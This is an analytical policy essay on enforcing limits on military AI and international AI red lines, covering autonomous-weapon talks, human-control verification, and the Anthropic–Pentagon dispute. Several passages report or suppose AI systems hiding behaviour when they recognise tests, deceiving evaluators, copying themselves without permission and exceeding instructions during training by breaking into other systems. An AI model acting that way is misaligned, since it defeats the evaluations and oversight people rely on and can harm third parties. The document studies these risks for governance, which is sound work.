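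The group settled on its text partly by removing safeguards. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing The Washington Post, reports that the American and Russian delegations had several provisions cut from the draft near the end. One would have required a person to verify a target identified by AI before a strike. Others would have required systems to operate "predictably" and "reliably", and required states to consider the ethics of using AI in combat.

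The deleted duty to verify targets would have been the easiest of these to enforce without inspecting the weapon, because an investigator could ask who verified a target, when, and what they saw. An investigator would have needed test results to enforce the words "predictably" and "reliably".

The convention's review conference ran in Geneva from 16 November until before dawn on 21 November. It gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the mandate says "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports.

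About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains that the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, tried and failed to start formal negotiations on a binding instrument. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier.

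Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from reviewing how states implement the convention's existing rules. Diplomats told reporters that Russian objections had caused some formal sessions to be cancelled, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Some observers and former military officials now think states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention. Such a process would avoid the veto, but the countries with the most advanced weapons could decline to join.

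### One drone, two settings

Suppose an army buys a drone with a camera, a radio, a warhead and software trained to recognise tanks. In one setting, the drone marks a tank on an operator's screen and waits for her to confirm the attack. In the other, it attacks as soon as its confidence that it has found a tank passes 90 percent. The difference could be one line in a configuration file, and drones in either setting would look the same in a satellite image, to a customs officer or to a soldier who found one in a field.

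The army could in good faith deliver every drone with confirmation switched on, then switch it off by radio on the morning of a battle. It would have a strong reason to if the enemy started jamming its signals, because a drone that waits for an answer it can't receive is useless.

Some older weapons can already fire either with or without a person approving each shot. The Phalanx is an American warship gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Its crew can let it search, track and fire automatically, because people may be too slow to approve each shot. Someone who recognizes a Phalanx in a photograph knows that it can fire by itself, but not whether the crew has set it to do so.

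A capability-based ban would avoid the problem by forbidding any weapon that can select and attack a target on its own, but it would also forbid the Phalanx, which few navies would give up. A use-based ban lets armies keep such weapons, but enforcing it means finding out how the software was set and what a person decided, neither of which can be seen from outside.

### Evidence from outside the weapon

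Published doctrine is the easiest evidence to get. A manual that requires an officer to approve each target gives a military court a standard for judging an officer who ignored the requirement. However, soldiers and engineers may not follow the manual.

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, recently found such a gap. It surveyed ten officials, each responsible for an AI weapon or tool, about six principles from a 2021 Pentagon memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says four told the office that their project's requirements did not match the principles. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, though the principles encourage this. The sample is small compared with the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten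 were at an early stage. Still, a foreign government can hardly tell from the memo whether a system will be monitored if the officials responsible for it don't know. Asking the department doesn't help much, since a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on reviews of particular weapons under Directive 3000.09.

Training is better evidence because it takes time and money. Observers at an exercise could see whether operators practise rejecting bad targets and calling off attacks. An army that never practises this is unlikely to manage it under fire. But good training doesn't show what soldiers do later, when they are tired and their commander wants results.

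Staffing can show that some kinds of control are impossible. If 20 operators launch 500 armed drones at once, they can't be steering every drone individually. Military hiring also leaves public evidence. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for unmanned weapons to begin operating by October 2027, and that the armed services were to receive direction on robotics careers by 4 December 2026. Analysts may eventually be able to count those jobs and compare them with the number of drones. The count wouldn't show what decisions the operators make, and one person might responsibly supervise 25 drones if most of them only carried cameras.

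A person needs a communication link to the weapon to approve a strike at the last moment. If jamming blocks every radio signal over a battlefield and drones without a fibre-optic cable still find and hit vehicles, nobody can be approving those final attacks. However, an operator may have selected each vehicle before the signal failed, and the drone may merely have followed it. A working link proves even less, since it shows only that a person could have intervened.

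The best evidence is the *engagement logs*, the records of each attack. A good log would include the picture the operator saw, the time she received it, her decision, and any change to the weapon's settings. But the army owns the logs and could edit, delete or withhold them. Even an accurate log doesn't show whether the operator studied the picture before she approved the attack.

Investigators who arrive after an attack usually have to work without logs. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used weapons including the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made drone, against retreating fighters. The panel said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The manufacturer replied that the drone could not choose and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The panel's public report did not establish whether any drone had chosen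 its own target. Wreckage can show that a drone carried an image-recognition processor, but the explosion may destroy the memory that held its settings.

An investigator can more easily prove that an attack killed civilians than that the weapon lacked human control. Humanitarian law already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. A court therefore wouldn't need to establish whether a drone was in autonomous mode to convict a commander who carelessly sent it into a market. But such a conviction wouldn't enforce a rule on human control, because an attack can break that rule even when it hits the right targets.

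### Sixty targets an hour

An operator who approves 60 targets an hour has at most a minute for each. In that minute she would have to decide whether the picture shows a military target, find out who else is nearby and judge whether the attack would do too much harm to civilians. A minute may be plenty when the target is a tank in an empty desert, but it is very little when the target is a man in a block of flats.

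An outsider can do this calculation without seeing the weapon if she knows how many targets are approved per hour and how many people share the work. The average time per target cannot exceed 60 minutes multiplied by the number of approvers and divided by the number of approvals per hour. At 60 approvals per hour, the limit is one minute with one approver and ten minutes with ten. An army that announces how many targets it hit in a day gives her a figure for the approval rate, and a defector or a leaked duty roster might reveal the number of approvers.

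The result is only an upper limit on the average review time per case. The operator might spend 50 minutes on the five hardest cases and approve the other 55 in the remaining ten minutes, at about 11 seconds each. She might also approve all 60 in the first five minutes and review nothing for the rest of the hour. The pace of approvals can therefore show that careful review was impossible, but not that it took place.

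The share of targets she rejects would be more informative. Suppose the system suggests 60 targets an hour and six of them are wrong. If her logs show that she rejects one suggestion in a hundred, she stops at most 0.6 errors an hour on average, so at least nine out of ten errors get through even if every rejection is correct.

But this test works only if somebody knows that the system is wrong one time in ten. Learning that requires checking a sample of its suggestions against reliable information, which is a form of model evaluation. If the error rate is unknown, an operator who approves 99 percent of suggestions could be careless or could be working with an excellent system.

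### Lavender

The best-known account of hurried approval is *'Lavender'*, Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender during the war in Gaza to mark people as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that it marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man.

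At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the error rate was right, about 3,700 of the people on the list were there by mistake. The army did not necessarily approve or attack everyone on the list, so neither figure is a count of strikes.

The army disputed the account. It said that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, and that analysts had to check independently whether each target was lawful. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without the logs.

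By the officers' account, the army could truthfully have said that a human approved every target. Lavender also wasn't an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, because it produced names and people carried out the strikes, so a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention would probably not have covered it. CSIS argues that the law should treat the software-run *kill chain*, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That definition might cover a system like Lavender, but an enforcer would still have to find out how long officers spent on each name.

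The publicly visible pace of Israeli bombing gave critics reason to doubt that review was careful, but the figure of 20 seconds for a review came from an officer who talked to a journalist. Enforcing rules on human control may therefore depend less on satellites than on protecting soldiers who report what happens inside a targeting room.

### Landmines and blinding lasers

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite earlier bans. The 1997 Ottawa Convention forbids countries to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines designed to explode when a person comes near or touches them. Such a mine is a very simple autonomous weapon that detects people with a pressure plate instead of a camera.

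The convention also distinguishes between two ways of setting off the Claymore, a mine that sprays steel balls in one direction. A soldier may lawfully fire it by remote control, but nobody may connect it to a tripwire so that the victim sets it off. The drone's two settings differ in the same way. However, a mine-clearance team can find a tripwire, while people who recover a crashed drone won't find the line of software that made it act without waiting.

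Landmines also leave unusually good evidence. They stay in the ground for decades, hospitals treat the people they injure, and experts can often identify the model. Parties to the convention report their stockpiles and have destroyed more than 50 million mines. The Landmine Monitor, a network of researchers, reports each year on who still uses them. Although the convention has no permanent inspectorate, its supporters have identified many cases of use.

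Evidence of breaches doesn't keep countries in a treaty, though. Russia, China and the United States never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland openly gave notice that they would leave, as the convention allows. They feared a Russian invasion and wanted mines to slow one down.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, is a closer precedent in one respect, because states adopted it before such weapons had spread. It bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to unaided eyes. It does not cover incidental blindness from lawful military uses of lasers, such as measuring distances or disabling cameras. The protocol does not provide for inspections, but a laser's power, wavelength and optics, and its maker's brochures and test reports, can show what it was designed for.

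That protocol has held up well, but armies gave up little by accepting it, because a weapon that blinds soldiers has few advantages over one that kills them or destroys their equipment. Autonomy, by contrast, helps with many military tasks. It is most valuable when jamming has cut every link to the weapon, which is also when outsiders know least.

Negotiators could make a ban on autonomous weapons more like these precedents by banning a design. They might, for example, forbid weapons that recognise and attack people but have no receiver through which an operator could stop them. An engineer could check whether a captured weapon has a receiver, but the rule would not cover a weapon whose receiver nobody uses.

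### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The company that supplies a weapon's software may be able to see settings that a government can hide from its rivals. In 2026 a dispute between Claude's developer, Anthropic, and the US Defense Department tested whether such a company can enforce its own limits. The department had a $200 million contract with Anthropic, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, and wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States.

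After talks collapsed, the department declared Anthropic a *supply chain risk* on 3 March under two laws, so that military contractors could be told not to use Anthropic's products. The company challenged both decisions, and on 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down the first. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the department was free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but not to punish the company for insisting on them and criticising the government in public.

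On 25 September an appeal court in Washington upheld the other decision by two votes to one. The law behind that decision defines a supply chain risk more broadly, and the majority held that it does not require malicious intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a potential military operation as a breach of its terms. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

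Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings before.

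*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that the department told MeriTalk it no longer uses Anthropic's products. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said more narrowly on 20 November that it was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. He also complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two limits Anthropic defended. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays his remarks from a CNBC interview.

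Anthropic had little ability to see how the military used its model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov, the version for government customers, after deployment. A provider that hosts a model for ordinary customers can read their requests, but one that hands a model to a military for use on secret networks may see nothing. CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had failed. The report does not show whether this use crossed either of Anthropic's limits, and the company may have had no way to find out.

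Anthropic could still influence the model through training. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeal court thought this alone could constrain military operations, even if Anthropic had no access after deployment. But training is a poor way to enforce a rule on human control. If an officer asks a model to rank 50 vehicles by military value, the request doesn't show whether a person will study the ranking or a program will pass it straight to a drone. A model trained to refuse whenever this was unclear would refuse much work that Anthropic allows.

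The department fought hard to remove the contract terms, which suggests they had some force, since a customer who planned to break them in secret could have signed and said nothing. Even unverifiable terms may affect officials who expect lawyers, colleagues or a future court to read them. But the department may have cared mostly about refusals in the middle of an operation, or about the principle that a company shouldn't tell an army how to fight.

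Suppliers are likely to have even less influence in future. Trump's June 2026 order requires contracts to bar vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Agencies must also end contracts with companies whose "repeated pattern of conduct" conflicts with the order. A company can still refuse to sell, but this prevents a forbidden use only if no competitor will supply a similar model.

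### Records or inspections

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies could prove human control by keeping tamper-proof records of each engagement, without opening their weapons to inspectors. An army could protect these records with a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. After each strike, the army would store the operator's video, commands and timings, and send an international body only the hash, which reveals nothing about the operation. If someone later questioned the strike, the army could show the record to inspectors, who would recalculate the hash and compare it with the one sent earlier to see whether anyone had changed the file.

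Inspectors could also compare the number of hashes with the number of strikes that satellites and witnesses recorded. A strike with no hash would be suspicious. But an army could fake a record by filming an actor pressing a button, or refuse to show the record when asked, perhaps claiming that the video would reveal a secret sensor. Even an honest record would not settle whether 20 seconds was enough.

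Sceptics reply that inspectors must examine a weapon's software to tell whether it waits for a person's confirmation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth see verification as a central obstacle because AI capabilities lie in software. They discuss intrusive inspections and limits on features that outsiders can observe, such as a system's physical characteristics or behaviour. Inspectors with full access could read the code, test the drone on a range and check whether it ever attacks without confirmation. Few armies would allow that, because anyone who understands how a weapon recognises tanks can learn how to disguise them.

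Inspecting the drone would also not be enough to establish human control. As in a nuclear command centre, the army could replace the software after the inspectors left, so they would need to control every update or return after every battle. Even if the drone did wait for confirmation, the inspectors would still have to find out whether the operator considered each target or approved everything. For that they would need the same logs, staffing figures and interviews as they would without inspecting the drone.

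Records are therefore the more useful evidence, but mainly against armies that let outsiders see them. A democracy with independent courts, a free press and soldiers who talk to journalists may have trouble hiding a policy of approving targets in seconds, while a closed state fighting on its own territory could hide one for years.

Others accept that nobody will verify a ban and want one anyway, because a treaty would stigmatise these weapons, guide honest armies and give prosecutors a rule to cite. The protocol on blinding lasers supports their case. But the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also lacked inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret weapons programme. The temptation to cheat would be closer to that with biological weapons than with blinding lasers, because an army that kept autonomous weapons despite a ban could gain a real advantage in battle.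 A treaty without verification would probably restrain the armies that already review targets carefully much more than those that don't.

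## Should red lines limit what people do with AI or what AI systems do?

A rule about AI can limit what people do, such as an army's order that soldiers approve every drone strike, or what the machine does, such as a treaty ban on drones that attack without approval. Campaigners for international *red lines*, limits on AI that should hold in all circumstances, want both kinds of rule. The two kinds differ in who breaks them, when the breach happens and how anyone could prove it.

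### Two ways to word a ban

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and eight co-authors distinguish red lines on use from red lines on behaviour in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). A red line on use restricts how people may use AI. A red line on behaviour names something an AI system must not do, even to fulfil a legitimate request. For example, an AI agent must not spy on people through webcams, even if this would help with its task. If a user asked the agent only whether a colleague was back at her desk, and the agent switched on the colleague's camera to find out, the user would have broken no rule about use.

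The table compares two pairs of rules.

| Rule | Who breaks it | When |
|---|---|---|
| No one may use AI to build a pathogen | The person who does so | When she uses AI for that purpose |
| No AI system may give substantial help in building a pathogen | Whoever the law makes answerable for the system, usually its developer | When the system gives the help, even if nobody then builds anything |
| No one may release self-copying agents | Whoever releases one | At release, even if the agent never copies itself |
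| No AI system may copy itself without permission | Whoever the law makes answerable for the system | When it copies itself, even if nobody has released it |

A court can't fine software, so a law on behaviour has to name a person or company who answers for the system.

The wording also affects what an authority has to prove. A system breaks a rule against *giving* help with a pathogen when it gives that help in a conversation, but it breaks a rule against *being able* to help as soon as training has made it capable, even if nobody asks. The second rule is a capability-based prohibition, and an authority would normally need model evaluation to enforce it before anyone gets the help. Some rules addressed to people also require testing. For example, applying the ban on releasing self-copying agents requires finding out whether an agent can copy itself.

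### From Beijing to the Global Call

Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the signatories of their statement included Russell, the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Andrew Yao, one of China's leading computer scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that AI systems should not do or be able to do:

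- copy or improve themselves without a person's explicit approval and help
- act to increase their own power unduly
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- carry out cyberattacks by themselves that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other four lines

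All five red lines concern AI systems. Those on copying, cyberattacks and deception prohibit systems from having the capability, while those on power and weapons prohibit the action. The scientists say developers should have to show convincingly, through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, covers both what people do with AI and what AI systems do. It urges governments to reach an international agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it. The campaign doesn't endorse a particular list of red lines, but its organisers' examples of uses to ban include delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI, social scoring, and weapons that kill without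 meaningful human control. Their examples of AI behaviours to ban include self-replication and helping to develop weapons of mass destruction.

The organisers sort their examples rather loosely. They count the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure as an AI behaviour, although releasing an agent is something people do.

The Athens Roundtable, a yearly conference on AI and law, discussed red lines in more detail in London in December 2025. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that 76 experts from 16 countries took part in a closed session and identified seven domains of unacceptable risk, but did not fully agree on particular lines. The table gives one proposal from each domain, and the last column is an interpretation of the proposal's wording.

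| Domain | A line that participants discussed | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety | AI must not encourage self-harm | Behaviour |
| Loss of control | AI must not update its own trained parameters in real time | Behaviour |
| Cyber-offensive capabilities | Nobody may deploy a model that can hide secret messages in its output | Capability |
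| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | AI must not give answers that help malicious people make such weapons | Behaviour |
| Critical infrastructure | AI may recommend actions, but a person must intervene before they take effect | Use and behaviour |
| Autonomous weapons and military escalation | Nobody may use AI to select or attack human targets without meaningful human control | Use |
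| Human rights and justice | Nobody may use AI to monitor people for their political beliefs | Use |

The participants named cyberattacks among the unacceptable risks, but their cyber proposals concerned secret communication and access to sensitive data. Unlike the Beijing statement, the proposals did not directly limit carrying out cyberattacks.

In its 2026 follow-up, the Global Call reported six workshops in five countries over six months, including the one in London. Its organisers say the same six domains came up independently at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because one campaign convened all the workshops, and people who attend a workshop on red lines probably tend to favour them. Agreeing that biological weapons are a concern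 is also much easier than agreeing on how much help a chatbot may give a biology student.

### Acts that nobody intended

Red lines on AI behaviour can cover harm that no person intended. During tests in 2026, for instance, AI agents took unauthorised action against real computer systems. A ban on using AI for hacking fits such a case poorly, because the people who ran the agents may have wanted only to measure the agents' abilities. A rule that an AI system must not break into computers covers the act directly, and the law can hold the developer responsible for it.

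Authorities can also apply some behavioural lines before release. If a test shows that a model gives dangerous help, its developer can correct the model before millions of people have access to it. To enforce a line on use, a provider might have to search a billion conversations for the few that cross it. With an open-weight model, testing before publication may be the last chance to prevent misuse.

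Russell and his co-authors hope that behavioural lines would also change how companies build AI. They want lines that a developer can't satisfy by adding a simple output filter. A company would need to monitor the whole system and test it rigorously, and might have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for a given use and setting. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already have to give high-confidence guarantees. Russell and his co-authors think similar demands would lead AI developers to design for safety from the start, instead of trying to remove harmful tendencies afterwards.

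### Thresholds and tests

Russell and his co-authors want a red line to be clear and measurable, to forbid something obviously unacceptable, and to apply everywhere. They acknowledge that some of their nine examples don't fully meet these criteria. Countries disagree about what counts as defamation or discrimination. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is obviously unacceptable but hard to define, because whether advice is effective depends on the user's intentions and existing knowledge.

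Athens participants suggested measuring some abilities with *uplift studies*, which compare what people achieve with and without AI. Suppose 100 novices attempt a laboratory task using only the internet, and another 100 also have a chatbot. If five in the first group succeed and fifteen in the second, the chatbot seems to have tripled the success rate, but with groups this small, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 18 percentage points. Even if a larger study showed that the gain was exactly 10 points, somebody would still have to decide whether that was "substantial" help. Schwab and colleagues found only two provisions that mention such studies, one in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and one in the UK AI Security Institute's description of its methods.

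Other thresholds can shift even when the AI system stays the same. One of the Global Call's examples would forbid the uncontrolled release of agents that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. The same agent could cross that line in March but not in June, if defenders had bought better tools by then. Athens participants noted that developers already use AI to train and improve other AI, so any cut-off for self-improvement would be contentious. It is also unclear how closely an engineer would have to read a model's proposed change to its successor for her sign-off to count as "explicit human approval".

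Regulators could save time by borrowing thresholds from the safety policies that leading developers have published, and Athens participants suggested that regulators measure whether companies keep to them. But the Global Call's organisers acknowledge that companies' definitions still need to be harmonised and strengthened. Companies can also change the thresholds they set for themselves.

Tests are also unreliable if a model behaves differently when it recognises one. The Future Society reports that researchers have already observed this in advanced systems. Suppose an agent copies itself without permission in 1 percent of real tasks, but recognises 95 percent of tests and never copies itself in those. Out of 1,000 tests, it will fail to recognise about 50, and there is a 60 percent chance that it won't copy itself in any of them. If it doesn't, the testers would conclude that the agent almost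 certainly copies itself in fewer than 0.3 percent of tasks, although the true rate is 1 percent.

The fifth Beijing line is meant to deal with this problem by forbidding systems that can consistently mislead their evaluators. But a system good enough at deception would pass the test for deception too. Researchers might catch it by making tests more realistic or examining the model's internal workings, though Athens participants thought current monitoring tools might not be enough.

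Testing is still useful, since a failed test reveals a danger. But the Beijing scientists would require developers to prove safety, which is much harder. They don't seem to think the science is ready for that. Their statement calls for better methods of evaluation, and the fifth IDAIS meeting again made evaluation a priority, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

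### Lines on human use

A red line on use leaves the same ability available for good purposes, because a court can treat a vaccine researcher and a terrorist differently even if they asked a model identical questions. It also doesn't require agreement on how capable a model may become, and it can be enforced with the threat of prison, which can deter people but not software.

A government can also restrict its own use of AI. A leader who promises not to delegate a nuclear launch to AI doesn't need a benchmark to know what the promise requires. One of the Athens proposals would instead prohibit any AI system "having the capability" to trigger a launch by itself. Under that rule, a model that is lawful on a laptop could be prohibited in a command centre.

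However, red lines on use depend on there being a person who knows what they are doing and can be caught. Russell and his co-authors expect governments to enforce these lines mainly by punishing violations afterwards. Such lines offer little protection against someone who expects to die in their own attack, and none against an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions, unless the law also punishes carelessness.

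Some lines on use would also add little to existing law. Making a biological weapon is already a crime in many countries, so a rule against making one with AI would mostly repeat existing bans. Several Athens participants wanted to apply the biological, chemical and nuclear weapons treaties to AI through court rulings instead of negotiating new treaties, which might be weaker. A behavioural line would add more here, because it would also require developers to prevent their AI systems from helping people make such weapons.

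### When an incident proves the breach

A legislature could avoid the need for an agreed test by holding the developer responsible when the forbidden behaviour occurs. Suppose an agent copies its parameters to a rented server without permission. The transfer appears in network logs, and the developer has no record of approving it. An authority could fine the developer without establishing what else the agent can do or whether a better test would have revealed the danger. The agent's good behaviour in earlier tests would be no defence. The developer could choose its own precautions, and the threat of a fine would give it a strong reason to choose effective ones.

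This compromise is attractive for behaviour that leaves a clear trace. It works less well for help with weapons, because a saved conversation shows what a chatbot told someone but not whether the help was substantial. It is also unclear who should pay if a third party has removed the safeguards from an open-weight model.

Someone also has to learn of the incident. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the places they studied, only the EU has a binding duty in force for AI providers to report serious incidents. They also cite Gomez and colleagues (2026), who compared the EU's AI Act with California's law on advanced models and found, among other gaps, no duty to report near misses. Such reports would be especially valuable under this approach because near misses can reveal dangerous behaviour before it harms anyone.

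Waiting for proof is a much worse idea when the harm is irreversible. A fine can't bring back people killed in a pandemic, and it may not deter the developer enough either. Suppose releasing a model carries a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 billion. If the developer is worth $500 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $500 million, a twentieth of the expected harm. A company that cared only about money would spend far too little on prevention.

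Self-copying may be irreversible too. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reproduces an earlier statement in which scientists recommended red lines that would require immediately terminating any system that crossed them, along with all its copies. That works only if people can find every copy, and an agent that had spread to computers around the world might have copies that nobody knew about.

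Legislators can reduce the problem by counting an early step as a breach. If the rule forbids an AI system from *attempting* to copy itself, an attempt that fails inside a sealed test computer is already a violation, and the developer has to act before any damage is done. The Future Society similarly wants governments to use incidents as early warnings and as evidence for new red lines. But a dangerous system may give no such warning, since a model might refuse a thousand requests about pathogens and then answer a dangerous one.

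Russell and his co-authors conclude that punishment after the event might not be enough for high-stakes uses and that governments should add preventive measures. Athens participants were more definite, with a strong consensus that evaluation by independent organisations should be mandatory before a model is released. Some of the most committed supporters of red lines therefore don't claim that governments can enforce them by observation alone.

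### What governments have banned so far

Governments have mostly drawn red lines in different places from where the campaigners would. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues collected, 54 percent fall within the Athens domains. In the EU, Brazil, Britain and Taiwan, nearly all of those concern manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice. Only one of the 127 addresses chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none addresses offensive cyber capability or the autonomous control of critical infrastructure.

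Under the Global Call's six domains, the share falls to 43 percent, mainly because there is no domain for human rights. Eight prohibitions from Article 5 of the AI Act, the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in the study, fit none of the six. They include the bans on scraping faces and live face recognition. The campaign doesn't oppose such bans, since it gives mass surveillance as an example of a possible red line.

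Loss of control accounts for more than half of the prohibitions in the remaining domains, but nearly three quarters of these come from the United Arab Emirates, which mostly contributes ethics guidance. The few governments that address the danger describe it in very different ways. Under Emirati principles, AI should not hurt or deceive people autonomously. New South Wales, in Australia, asks its agencies about limits on self-replication and about switches that stop a system immediately. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's code of practice commits its signatories not to proceed when they judge a risk unacceptable. No two of these share a threshold or a trigger, so negotiators could not simply copy existing national rules into a treaty.

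According to Schwab and colleagues, bans cluster where older law offers a starting point. This explanation fits loss of control better than cyberattacks, since many countries have had laws against hacking for decades.

The study's exclusions matter most in the domains where it found the fewest restrictions. Because it left out the United States, China, defence and national security, it has no figure for autonomous weapons and may have missed restrictions on cyber or biological capabilities. It also counted only provisions connected with general-purpose AI, so someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers may still commit an ordinary crime, even in a country where the study found no prohibition. The study found no rule in any of the twenty jurisdictions that forbids a developer to supply a model capable of such an attack.

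## Do bans on uses reach dangers that arise in training or inside the developer?

An AI model can do damage before its developer supplies it to anyone. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the developers OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of agents that took unauthorized action against real systems and people during tests. A ban on a use works best when a person chooses a forbidden act and somebody else can notice it in time. How much such bans help to prevent a catastrophe therefore depends on what would cause it.

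### Five routes to catastrophe

| Route | Is there a use to forbid? | Does a person choose it? | Can an outsider notice before the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse after release, such as planning a biological attack with a chatbot | Yes | Yes, the attacker | Sometimes, if a company hosts the model; hardly ever on a private computer |
| Delegation of a critical decision, such as letting a model launch missiles or run a power grid | Yes | Yes, a commander or manager | Sometimes at a civilian utility; rarely in a military command |
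| Theft of a model's weights | No, the theft is a crime but not a use of AI | Yes, the thief | Rarely, and the developer may not notice either |
| An agent that exceeds its instructions during training or testing | Not an obvious one, since the exercise itself is lawful | Somebody chooses the exercise, but nobody chooses the harmful act | Rarely, until a victim notices |
| AI that directs AI research inside a company | Yes in principle, but existing bans don't cover it | Managers choose to delegate the research, but may not foresee the result | Rarely, unless the company or an employee reports it |

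Bans on particular uses suit misuse and delegation best, because in both cases a person decides to do something that legislators can describe in advance. The main difficulty is noticing a breach in time.

A ban on uses applies to someone who steals a model's weights only once he does something forbidden with the copy. If he works for a foreign intelligence service, the ban will do little to restrain him, so the developer has to prevent the theft. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model a company keeps for its own use may be more valuable than anything it has released. They list precautions such as keeping development computers off the internet, limiting who can reach the model and watching for disloyal staff. These cost money and slow the work, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to skimp on them. A use ban doesn't cover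 poor security, because poor security isn't a use of AI.

An agent can exceed its instructions because of how developers train it. They have it repeatedly attempt tasks, such as writing code, running programs or attacking practice computers, and reinforce whatever scores well. The agent may find a way to score well that nobody intended, for instance by leaving the practice network and breaking into another system to look for answers.

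AI that directs AI research is the hardest of the five to recognise as a danger while it is happening. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) summarises the worry that systems that design and train their successors could improve so quickly that people can no longer understand, audit or control the result. He gives the early example of Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which made the company's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

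The use of AI models in AI development is growing. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, so the figures are rough. A ban on this use would be hard to define, because legislators would have to decide which of a series of ordinary requests goes too far. For example, a manager might ask a model to make a training run slightly cheaper, then to choose the next experiment, then to write the tests for the next model.

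### Does the AI Act apply inside the developer?

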